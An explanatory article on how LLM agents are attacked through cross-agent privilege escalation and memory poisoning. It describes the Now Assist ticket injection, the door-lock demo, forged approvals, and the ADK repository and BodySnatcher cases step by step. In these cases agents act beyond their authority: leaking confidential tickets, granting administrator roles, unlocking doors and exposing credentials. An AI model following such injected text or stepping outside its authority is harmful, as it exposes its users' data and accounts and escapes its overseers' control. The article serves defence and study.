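# Cross-agent privilege escalation and memory that survives credential resets in LLM assistants

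## What agents, credentials and persistent memory are

Cross-agent privilege escalation and memory poisoning are two attacks on assistants that run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In cross-agent privilege escalation, an attacker uses a second agent to obtain data or take an action that was not directly available to either the attacker or the first agent. In memory poisoning, an attacker causes an assistant to save false facts or instructions, which then influence later sessions. Both attacks work because an LLM may carry out instructions in text that it should only read. This weakness began to matter once companies connected LLMs to mailboxes, file stores, payment systems and one another, and let them keep notes from one conversation to the next.

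### How an agent works

An agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to read data or change things in other systems. The model only takes in and produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the host, does everything else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the host shows the model a description of each available tool, the model emits a structured request, the host executes it, and the result returns to the model as text, which may shape the next request. For example, if someone asks an assistant to move a meeting, the model requests a calendar lookup, and the host performs it and returns the entries. The model then requests a change, and the host makes it.

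Apart from its training, a model at any given step can draw only on its context window, one long text that holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The agent itself adds much of this text. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agentic systems as taking in instructions and then fetching further context based on them. The user who sets the task therefore usually has not seen most of what the model will read.

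The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries co-wrote, adds memory and planning workflows to the list of parts. It also notes that some systems create sub-agents on their own to handle pieces of a task.

### Credentials, held and borrowed

A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, session cookie, API key or access token. A website leaves a session cookie in the browser after sign-in so the user doesn't have to type the password on every page. An API key is a secret string that one program presents to another. An access token does a similar job, often for a limited time and a limited set of actions.

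Agents need credentials to do anything useful, and they get them in several ways. Some have their own keys or tokens, which they present to services and, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out, to other agents. Many use a person's credentials instead. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity, describes people giving agents their personal and work passwords, or running an agent on their own computer under their own account, where it can impersonate them. OpenAI describes the agent in its Atlas browser as clicking and typing inside the user's browser "just as you would", so it can use sites where the user has already signed in without being given a password. A more careful method is OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a service to issue a token to another program without giving that program a password. According to Booth and colleagues, OAuth is the primary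 method of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools.

Many of these credentials, including static API keys and bearer tokens, work for anyone who presents them. NIST stresses that such keys and tokens do not prove who is calling. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request on a specific person's behalf. Software often skips the authorisation check. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three public toolkits for building agents and found that by default they control which tools an agent has, but not whether it may make a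 particular call with particular values. He is a lone researcher promoting his own remedy, but he tied the audit to published code that anyone can inspect.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Conventional software can be built to keep commands separate from data. For example, a website can look up customers by sending its database a fixed query with a slot for the name, and the database will treat anything a visitor types there as a name. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that LLMs have no such separation. An LLM predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which can include both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email.

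Developers label the text a chat model receives with markers that show whether each passage comes from the developer, the user or a tool. These sources are supposed to carry different degrees of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained simple classifiers to recognise the marker from that activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker.

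They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The passages in which the model reasoned to itself registered as its own reasoning with 85% probability under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The result depended on how the passages sounded and hardly at all on how they were marked. This is a single conversation in one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models. The measure also predicts behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the classifiers detected the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% where they detected the most.

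Could better training close the gap entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, argue that it cannot. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses the same table whoever wrote the token. The word "send" in the developer's instructions and the word "send" in a spam email start out as the same numbers. Now imagine an ideal observer who sees only the numbers inside the model and has to guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text, when each is equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

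P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sorts of text lie inside the model. It is 0 when they produce identical patterns and 1 when the patterns never overlap. At 0.98 the best possible observer is still wrong once in a hundred times, and an attacker is free to go on rephrasing a message until it falls among the errors.

The overlap is obvious for single tokens. Pant and colleagues assume it also exists deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has changed the numbers, so their impossibility result depends on whether this is true of real models. The findings of Ye and colleagues are a good reason to think the assumption holds today. The result also covers only decisions that the model itself makes, which Pant and colleagues take to include writing to memory. It does not apply where separate software decides whether a tool call or a memory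 write goes ahead.

People who build and defend these systems have come to much the same view. Delimiters and role labels are good practice but not a hard boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which carries some weight because the company offers a browser agent. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, hostile data can do damage through the values that an agent passes to its tools, even when the agent obeys no outside instruction. For example, an agent following only its user's orders could copy a false account number from an invoice into a payment.

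Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the assistant supplies the manipulative text. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are hidden in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who never touches a recruiter's system but hides text in a CV, knowing that the system will score it. The victim of indirect injection is often the user. *Generative AI Models* (2024) notes that the hidden text can displace the user's request as well as the developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described the indirect form when most work assumed that the attacker would be the user, and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and other systems.

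### The confused deputy

What an injected instruction can do depends on the authority of the agent that follows it. In computer security, such an agent is called a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and can be manipulated by a party who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

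Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a system directory. Anyone could run it and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in the same directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

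Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to write there. It cannot refuse the system directory, because someone with proper access may want output there. Banning the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The code was correct until somebody added the licence. According to Hardy, the problem is that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who starts it and the licence it holds, and cannot indicate which it is using for a given file.

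Hardy proposed using capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would pass in a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not cause a write to it. Hardy had a stake in this solution because his firm, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities, but his diagnosis of the problem doesn't depend on that product.

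An agent that sorts its user's email is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts with the user's authority on input that comes partly from strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and contracts. An attacker who controls one minor tool in the agent's workflow can use carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

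Confusion is harder to prevent in an agent than in Hardy's compiler. The compiler already distinguished the statistics file from the user's file and lacked only a way to express that distinction. An agent infers its task from the text in its context window, some of which an attacker may have written. For this reason, David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable". A classical confused deputy can be fixed, but he thinks designers can only reduce the likelihood and damage of confusion in an LLM. The discussion of delegation gives the precise condition under which one agent becomes a confused deputy for another.

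### Persistent memory

An LLM does not normally learn from its conversations. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and the contents of its context window are lost when a session ends. Persistent memory is text or records that an assistant's software saves and loads into the context window in later sessions. The model receives a memory as more text and, as with other text in the context window, may not be able to tell who it came from.

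The simplest form of persistent memory is a list of short facts about the user, such as a preference for morning flights or a manager's name. The model usually decides what to save, sometimes because the user asked, and the host adds the list to each new conversation. Session summaries are longer. The model writes one when a conversation ends or outgrows the context window, and a later session starts from it. A summary can easily mix what the user wanted with what a document contained, and nobody can separate the two afterwards unless the software keeps provenance, a record of where each memory came from and who authorised it.

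Other assistants keep a searchable store of past interactions, whole or in pieces, and load only the few entries closest to the current request, typically in meaning. An entry can go unused for months and then be loaded when someone asks a related question.

Instruction files are text files, in a project folder or the agent's own directory, that the host loads at start-up, before the user types anything. Developers write them to set rules, such as how to test the code or which style to follow, so the agent treats their contents as instructions. An agent with permission to edit files can often edit these too.

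### Credential resets

A credential reset replaces or revokes credentials. It is the standard response to a suspected break-in. Resets take several forms because credentials leak in different ways.

If someone learns a user's password, for example through a fake login page or a leak at another site where the user had the same one, changing the password stops that person from signing in again. It may not stop someone who copied a session cookie, because the cookie lets its holder use the account without entering a password. Services offer a forced sign-out for that case and for a stolen laptop with its accounts still open. It cancels existing sessions and makes every device sign in again.

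Programs use keys where people use passwords, and the equivalent of a password reset is key rotation, in which the owner issues a new key and retires the old one. Organisations rotate keys after a known leak. Many also rotate them on a schedule, because a key can sit in a log file for a long time before anyone notices, and rotation limits how long a copy remains useful. Token revocation withdraws the access a user has granted to a particular application or agent. It is useful when that application has been compromised or the user no longer trusts it, and it doesn't affect the user's password or other connections.

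All of these measures protect against an intruder who has a copy of a credential by making that copy useless. An attacker who has planted a sentence in an assistant's memory may not have such a copy. After the reset, the owner signs in again, the assistant receives its new credentials, and the host loads the memory as before. Products differ in which stored items survive each kind of reset.

When one agent hands a task to another, which is called delegation, the credential that reaches the final system may belong to neither the person who made the request nor the agent that first read it. Surapani and colleagues want designers to ask "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain". A second question is what text still steers the assistant after its owner has replaced every password, key and token, and who wrote that text.

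## How one agent gains privileges by asking another

Delegation lets hostile text get past the limits of the agent that reads it. An agent that can only read email cannot make a payment, however persuasive the email. But if it can hand tasks to a second agent that does make payments, the email only has to get the first agent to request one.

Surapani and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that starts in an invoice inbox. A user asks an agent, A, to summarise the invoices, but one message contains a stranger's request for a payment. A treats the request as part of its task and passes it to a finance agent, B. The user gave A permission only to read, but A's message to B doesn't mention that limit. B calls the payment system with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment system identifies B correctly but cannot detect that the order came from a stranger's email.

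The limit gets lost because A typically describes the task to B in a few sentences of ordinary language, which can easily leave out who asked, why, and what they did not allow. Each further handover can lose more of this information. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem, where the final action carries a valid credential but is no longer connected to what the user authorised.

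*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the confused deputy and the sub-agent with more authority than its task requires as separate threats. The extra authority makes a compromise more damaging. A finance agent that could only draft payments for a person to approve would be just as easy to confuse, but confusing it would do much less harm.

### The condition for a confused deputy

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state exactly when an agent is a confused deputy. They represent a system as a graph of users, agents, files, databases and other sources. R is the set of permissions, and the pair (x, y) belongs to R if x may access or influence y. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target and

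(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

An agent is a confused deputy when it uses its own access to a resource on behalf of someone who has no right to that resource. In their example, an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, because it also does administrative work. If the assistant runs the query, it is a confused deputy, even though the employee signed in properly and asked openly.

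The user in this condition is the signed-in person who started the task, so the condition is too narrow for the invoice attack, where the user may well have the right to make payments. Siu and colleagues cover text from outsiders under indirect prompt injection, which they say requires that at least one instruction behind the action came from an unauthenticated source and that the action does not serve the user's task. They include the second requirement because people often want an agent to follow outside text. For example, someone who asks for help with a recipe from a website wants the agent to use the recipe's oven temperature.

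Replacing the user with the author of the text gives a condition for escalation by request. Let w be the author, A the agent that reads the text, and B the agent that A calls. Escalation occurs when B accesses the target because of w's text, although

(w, target) ∉ R but (B, target) ∈ R

Usually A has no right to the target either, which is why the attacker needs B.

Ordinary access-control systems already hold the permissions in R, so software can check them. It is harder to determine whether an agent acted "because" of a particular instruction. Siu and colleagues define one ideal function that picks out the inputs that served as instructions for an action, and another that traces each input to its source. They present these functions as a specification of the information a defence would need, and accept that real systems can only approximate them.

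In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define escalation more broadly, as any action outside the smallest set of actions that the user's request requires, whatever the permissions are. This includes an administrator's agent opening a file that the administrator may read but the task doesn't need, or an agent running a harmless but unnecessary search. They acknowledge that the smallest set is often unknown in advance.

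### How far a request can travel

An agent's reach is the union of its own permissions and those of every agent it can call, directly or through others:

reach(A) = P(A) ∪ P(B₁) ∪ … ∪ P(Bₙ)

Here P stands for an agent's permissions, and B₁ to Bₙ are the agents that A can call.

A company might have three agents, each with its own account. All three can search the staff directory. The triage agent's only other permissions are to read incoming support tickets and give each one a label from a fixed list. The records agent's only other permissions are to read and edit contracts and to read payroll. The mail agent can also send email to outside addresses. The triage agent can call the records agent, which can call the mail agent.

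The three lists have nine entries in total, but directory search appears in all of them, so there are seven different permissions. A stranger who writes a support ticket may be able to reach all seven, although the triage agent's settings show an administrator only three.

Suppose the company now stops the records agent from calling the mail agent. The triage agent's reach falls only from 7 to 6, but it loses the permission an attacker would need to send the payroll file out of the company after reading it. The attacker needs the chain because the records agent can read the file but cannot send it, while the mail agent can send things but has access to nothing worth stealing. Ji and colleagues describe the same pattern on Android phones, where two apps pool their permissions to do what neither could do alone. Surapani and colleagues point out that checking each tool separately will miss this,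 because every individual access is authorised.

Reach grows fastest when any agent can call any other. Three agents have 6 possible links, and ten agents have 90. In a fully connected group, every agent has the same reach, so the mail agent in the example would go from 2 permissions to 7. Giving one agent a new permission would then extend the reach of them all.

Reach is an upper limit on the damage and does not measure how likely an attack is to work. B may refuse the task, a person may have to approve it, or B's permissions may depend on who started the work.

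### The Now Assist case

ServiceNow makes software that companies use for help desks and other internal work. Its Now Assist feature includes agents that can pass tasks to one another even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni published an article describing how a support ticket could exploit this. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, ran the tests and wrote the article, which also promotes AppOmni's product for monitoring these agents.

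Now Assist agents can recruit each other under three conditions, and the default settings met all of them. First, the language model has to support discovery of other agents, and both available models did. Second, the agents have to belong to the same team, and the platform automatically teamed up agents that an administrator deployed to the same chat channel. Third, an agent has to be discoverable, and agents became discoverable when they were published. When an agent needs help, one background component manages the handover and another searches the team for the most suitable discoverable agent. According to Costello, most users and even administrators don't know these components exist.

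For the test, Costello deployed several agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. Two came with the product. One read and categorised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update a wide range of records. He then created a user with few privileges, who could write tickets but not read other people's. The platform's access rules correctly stopped this user from opening a confidential ticket.

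As that user, Costello wrote a new ticket and hid instructions in its description for any agent that read it to copy the confidential ticket's contents into the new one, with help from other agents if necessary. The administrator then used the categorising agent on the new ticket. Agents in Now Assist run with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, unless someone has configured them otherwise, so they carried out the instructions with the administrator's privileges. The confidential text ended up in the new ticket, where the user who wrote that ticket could read it.

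ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role and, on a system that could send email, to email information out. He reports no success rates, so it is unclear how many attempts the attacks took. The attacks depend on tools that act without a person's approval, which administrators can require for powerful tools.

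ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company revised its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News that it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default options. The two sides disagree over whether those defaults are acceptable. AppOmni has the better argument, since a company could have exposed itself without making any unusual choice.

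ServiceNow's answer confirms how the attack works but not how reliably it succeeds. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident. Its compilers found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

Under Siu and colleagues' condition, the agents were confused deputies for the ticket's author, not for the administrator, who was allowed to read the confidential ticket. A check on the administrator's permissions would therefore have approved every step.

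### A search agent and a door lock

The attacker in the Now Assist case had to wait for a privileged user. Ji and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which the second agent's own tools were enough. They used AIOS-AutoGen, a framework that sends each agent's messages to all the others and runs agents much as a phone runs apps. In their scenario, a household already has an agent that controls the smart locks. The user then installs a third-party web browser app that comes with a search agent.

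The search agent cannot operate the locks. Its developer instructions, which the user cannot see, direct it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before it searches. When the user runs a search, the agent broadcasts the unlock request, and the lock agent unlocks the door. Because every agent receives every message, the search agent can affect everything in the house through the other agents.

Ji and colleagues report that an attacker who didn't write the search agent can still make an honest one send the same request by hiding instructions in the content it retrieves. They also got proof-of-concept attacks to work on two more systems, standard AutoGen and AIOS-MetaGPT. Their conclusion that the weakness is pervasive in multi-agent systems goes further than their evidence. The three systems overlap heavily, since two run on AIOS and two use AutoGen, and the paper gives case studies instead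 of success rates because no large benchmark for such attacks existed. The demonstration does show that an agent can accept another agent's request as sufficient authority to open a door. Ji and colleagues use it to motivate their own access-control framework.

### Does a forged approval work?

The lock agent acted on a bare request. Many companies put a reviewing step between the agent that gathers information and the agent that acts. An attacker would then have to get past it, perhaps by claiming that somebody has already approved the action. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this tactic in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*.

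Their pipeline has four parts. A Supervisor, which is ordinary software with no language model, passes each task along in a fixed order. A Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, and a Validator approves or rejects the task. An Executor then carries it out on a sandboxed database of 1,000 email records, so the researchers could see whether an attack changed any data. They ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times each with the same open model, for 180 trials in each main condition.

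In the first attack, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely stated the task had approval and gave a confidence score and a claim about its source. The Validator saw the Researcher's summary and didn't know where it came from. In the second attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval every time. They call this memory poisoning because the agents share a record of the task, but the attack happens within a single run and involves no persistent memory.

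The protected pipeline had two checks before the Executor. One required a signed, single-use token tied to the task. The other was a policy check by separate software, which determined whether the proposed action was allowed on that resource, regardless of the Validator's output. Some trials added an Observer, an extra model call that removed claims of prior approval before they reached the Validator.

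| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token and policy check | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token, policy check and Observer | 0% | 7.4% |
| Validator replaced | None | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | Token and policy check | 0% | 0% |

The forged approval never led to an unsafe action, even with no protection, but it made the Validator so strict that it blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% is probably chance, because the token and policy check apply only after the Validator has approved something, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

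The 100% figure shows that an unprotected Executor will act on any approval it receives. It does not measure how easily an attacker can persuade a model, because the replaced Validator approved everything by design and never consulted one.

The two checks together stopped every one of these actions. To find out which check was responsible, Safin and colleagues gave the attacker the key that signs the tokens and ran the 60 tasks again with each check on its own. The policy check still stopped everything, but the token was no better than no protection because the attacker could sign a valid one. They conclude that a signature "authorizes provenance, not permission". A token might still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but they did not test that.

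Their first policy was based on the same labels used to grade the results, so it was almost guaranteed to succeed. They then wrote a second policy by hand, without the labels, and it gave the same protection. The second policy agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, but the same group wrote both, and other people might have made different judgments.

The Validator's resistance probably does not carry over very far to other systems. The false approval was conspicuous, and Safin and colleagues expect that a more plausible one could succeed. The Observer trials give this some support. Once the Observer had removed the suspicious claims, the Validator blocked far fewer safe tasks but also approved 4.2% of the unsafe ones, which the policy check then stopped. Its perfect record before that seems to have come from general caution rather than accurate assessment of individual tasks. The containment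 result is more likely to generalise, because the policy check does not read the retrieved text, so no wording in a document can change its decision.

### Whose identity the second agent uses

When agent A calls agent B, B can run as the user who started the task, as its own service account, or as A, and the policy check applies that identity's permissions. In the three-agent example, this choice changes what an attacker can reach through a hostile ticket. Suppose a clerk may use four of the seven permissions (the triage agent's three and reading contracts) and an administrator may use all seven.

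| The agents that A calls run as | Triage agent's reach when a clerk starts the task | Reach when an administrator starts it |
|---|---|---|
| The user who started the task | 4 | 7 |
| Their own service accounts | 7 | 7 |
| The calling agent | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, the triage agent also runs as the user. In the other two rows, it has its own account with three permissions.

**Running as the user** blocks the salary request in Siu and colleagues' example, because the agent can do no more than the employee could. It doesn't protect against instructions in text from outsiders. The agent follows those instructions with the rights of whichever user has it process the text, so an attacker can leave a ticket in the queue and wait for an administrator. The agents in the Now Assist case ran as the user.

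It also makes every agent depend on the platform identifying the user correctly. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* reports a separate AppOmni finding that an attacker could impersonate a ServiceNow user. One built-in agent could create records in any database table, so an attacker impersonating an administrator could use it to create a new account with full administrator rights.

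ServiceNow offers role masking to narrow this exposure. *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, updated in May 2026, explains that a masked agent gets only the user's roles that are also on the agent's permitted list. If the company in the example masked the records agent so it could only search the directory and read contracts, the administrator's figure in the table would fall from 7 to 4. The records agent would lose payroll and contract editing, and the mail agent could no longer send email, because it gets its roles from the records agent that calls it. Masking would probably have stopped Costello's agent from handing out the administrator role. It would have been less useful against the copying, because an agent that manages tickets needs to read and edit them.

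**A separate service account** puts a fixed limit on what B can do. B cannot use an administrator's wider powers, but anyone who can call B, or whose text can get an agent to call B, has a route to the account's permissions. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* calls this option an "AI user" and recommends it only where there is a specific need, such as when an agent must complete work that requires privileges its caller lacks.

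This feature meets Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy, but it has legitimate uses. A clerk with no access to payroll might reasonably ask an agent to confirm that a colleague's expenses have been paid. This access is safe only if the agent answers that question but refuses a request for the whole payroll file. ServiceNow's access lists do not enforce that limit, because they determine who may call an agent, not what the agent may then do. Attacks are also harder to trace, because the service at the end of the chain may record only B's account and not the person who started the task.

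**Running as the calling agent** prevents an agent from gaining privileges by asking another. While working for the triage agent, the records and mail agents would have only its three permissions, so a hostile ticket could reach only what the triage agent can already reach alone. The triage agent could still use the other agents' skills. However, companies often set up a second agent because it has access that the first one lacks. If the triage agent has to fetch contracts, the company must give it permission to read them, and an attacker could then get at the contracts without the records agent.

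Real systems mix these designs. By default, a ServiceNow agent runs as a "dynamic user", which takes the identity of the person, automated trigger, workflow or parent agent that invoked it. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that administrators can no longer save an agent's configuration without setting who can discover the agent and which identity it runs under.

The combination matters because ServiceNow checks each component's access list against the identity of the component directly before it. In a chain of dynamic users with masks, the set of available roles can shrink or stay the same at each step, but it can't grow. This limit on delegated authority is called attenuation. A single AI user in the chain breaks it, because an AI user runs with all of its own roles regardless of what came before. If a clerk without payroll access starts a workflow that runs as an AI user with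 payroll access, ServiceNow checks the next agent's access list against the AI user instead of the clerk.

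## How an agent's account or files can unlock another agent

In the attacks described so far, the first agent sent the second a request. An agent can also trigger another without sending it a request. Many automated jobs start after an event such as a new comment or an incoming message, and the software checks which account caused the event before proceeding. Other programs trust anything in a particular folder. An agent that controls a trusted account, or can write to a trusted folder, can get a stranger's instructions past these checks.

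### A triage agent with a collaborator's account

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Google develops the Python version in adk-python, a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone can open an issue there to report a bug, or a pull request to propose a code change. The change takes effect only when a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, merges it. Trusted people can also receive collaborator status.

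*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a repository that ran its own agents. One agent was open to the public and could start others that only trusted people were supposed to start. Lisichkin did the research for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems.

The public agent sorted incoming pull requests. Its tools let it read a pull request, attach a label and post a comment. The restricted agents reviewed code or followed other instructions when someone called them in a comment. The software checked that the commenter had trusted status before starting them.

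The weakness was in how the public agent posted its comments. The developers had given it an ordinary user account, adk-bot, and a personal access token, a long-lived credential that lets a program act as a particular user. The account was a collaborator, so if a stranger's pull request could get the public agent to write a comment that called a restricted agent, the comment would pass the check.

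This meets the condition for escalation by request, because the stranger had no right to start the restricted agent but adk-bot did. The connection would have been hard for an administrator to see, because the public agent had no tool for calling other agents. An administrator who checked only which agents it could call would have counted just its own three permissions. A complete count also has to include the permissions of every agent that reacts to something the public agent can produce, in this case a comment.

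Lisichkin tested the idea in a copy of the setup, using one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. The agent ignored his first planted instructions but followed a later version. The agent's comment then started a restricted agent, which turned out to have no limits on the commands it could run. Lisichkin says this let him run code on the runner, the temporary machine that carries out each automated job, and take the job's token.

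That token could change issues and pull requests but not code. Its holder could still deceive people by editing other users' comments and approving a pull request in the name of GitHub's automation account. In his test project, Lisichkin staged a fake review in which one person appeared to request an automated check and the check appeared to approve the change.

### A second pair of agents

Over the weekend after Lisichkin's first discovery, Google added new automation to the repository, built on its Antigravity coding agent. One job analysed new issues from the public and commented on them. Another wrote a fix for an issue and opened a pull request, but only after an owner, member or collaborator requested this in a comment. The agent that analysed issues also posted as adk-bot, so it could make the request that triggered the second job.

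The fixing agent's only safeguard restricted the commands it could run but not the files it could write. Lisichkin found ways to make the permitted commands run an attacker's code on the runner. An injected instruction could also make the agent use those commands to act on GitHub as adk-bot, which the safeguard allowed. An attacker could reach three credentials on the runner: adk-bot's access token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud service account. Lisichkin's video shows the attack from a public issue to the access token arriving on a server he controlled.

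The analysing job, which anyone could start, already held the same three credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026). The collaborator check therefore controlled who could have the agent write and submit code, but it didn't keep any of these credentials out of the job that was open to the public. This makes the case a weaker example of separated privileges than Pillar's description suggests, though the check did fail as Lisichkin says.

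### What was live and what Pillar tested

Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The vulnerable design was in production, but no one is known to have carried out the whole attack there.

| Step | In the live repository | In Pillar's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text controls what a public agent posts | Yes, in another researcher's harmless trial | Yes |
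| The public agent posts as a collaborator | Yes | Yes, through a test account |
| A trusted account's comment starts a restricted agent | Yes, when a person wrote it | Yes, when the public agent wrote it |
| The restricted agent leaks a credential | No known case | Yes |
| An attacker's code enters the project | No known case | Not shown |

In the harmless trial, another researcher had induced the agent that sorted pull requests to post a marker phrase. Lisichkin also sent Google a log of other people's injection attempts in the repository, so outsiders were already probing these agents.

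He used the copy he describes for the first pair of agents. He doesn't say where he recorded the attack on the second pair, and Pillar had not yet answered The Hacker News' questions about the test environment when the site published its article. If he used a copy again, the token that reached his server was a stand-in for adk-bot's, and the video would prove that the method works but not that anyone took a credential belonging to Google.

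### How far the attack could have gone

What a thief could do with adk-bot's token depended on its permissions, which were not public. The file that defined the fixing job declared write access to the repository, but that setting applied to the temporary token GitHub creates for each job, and this job used adk-bot's token instead. Lisichkin accepts that public information cannot show whether a thief could have put code directly into the main branch, the project's official version. However, his timeline entry for 2 July calls the token "broadly scoped" without giving evidence.

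Google told Pillar that the cloud key gave access to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. Google did not say whether the key allowed anything else.

A maintainer would still have had to merge any pull request from the hijacked agent, and Google told Pillar that code went through a further internal import and review before reaching its codebase. These checks matter because the worst outcome would have been malicious code in a toolkit that many other developers install. Lisichkin showed how to steal credentials and fake a review, but not how to get code past the people who check it. The Hacker News reports that the weakness was in the repository's automation, not in the ADK package that developers download, and it found no sign of a compromised release.

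### Google's response

Lisichkin reported the two pairs of agents separately. His first report reached Google on 2 June 2026, and Google accepted it the next day. On 9 July, Google's reward panel decided not to pay him, because the attacker would still have had to trick a maintainer into merging the change. Google credited the finding on its honourable-mentions page and confirmed that it had hardened the repository.

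Google accepted the second report on 5 June, the day it arrived. A patch dated 9 June deleted the analysing job, the fixing job and a third job that analysed pull requests because, according to the patch, they processed untrusted text with broad repository credentials. Pillar confirmed on 2 July that the jobs were gone, and Google declared the issue fixed on 21 July. Google had not decided on a reward for this report when Pillar published its article on 3 August.

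The Hacker News checked the repository the next day and found none of the three files. Google's patch and this check are good evidence that the design existed and that Google considered it unsafe. The evidence that the exploits worked comes from Pillar's own account and videos.

### Creating an administrator from an email address

ServiceNow's platform had a different weakness, which AppOmni calls BodySnatcher. It let an attacker without an account give orders to an agent while impersonating another user. Aaron Costello found it in October 2025 and published the details in January 2026, after his article on Now Assist agents that recruit one another.

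Employees can use ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, from outside programs such as Slack. The platform must check that each message comes from an approved program and identify the employee who wrote it. When ServiceNow extended this system to connect outside AI agents with its own, it protected the new connections with a fixed secret that was the same for every customer. It identified employees by email address alone, without a password or a second factor such as a code from a phone. Anyone with the secret could send messages as any employee whose email address they knew.

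This would have been a fairly small problem if the attacker could only have used the chatbot. Its conversations follow paths that developers set in advance, and its replies went to a preset address that the attacker didn't control. Costello could send support staff a message that appeared to come from a colleague and hope they acted on it.

But the same connection could also start AI agents. To run outside testing, an agent only had to be active and the user had to have permission to run it, although Costello writes that people familiar with the platform generally believed someone had to deploy the agent to a suitable chat channel first. These two requirements also applied to the built-in agent that could create records in any table, including the ones that hold user accounts and their roles.

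Writing as an administrator, Costello told this agent to create a new account and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary password reset process and signed in.

The agent's tool required supervision, so the agent asked for approval before each change. The questions went to the preset address, where Costello couldn't read them, but he knew they were coming and sent his approval as the same administrator. The approval requirement didn't stop him because the platform mistook him for the person who was supposed to give it.

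As CX Today points out, the attack relied on traditional mistakes, such as a shared secret, and required no clever prompt injection. The record agent followed an order from someone who, as far as it could tell, was an administrator. It made the attack more powerful by turning a one-way message into a new account with full control of the system. ServiceNow built the connection that Costello used for other companies' agents, and he was able to take the place of one, which shows that such a connection may reveal little about who is on the other end.

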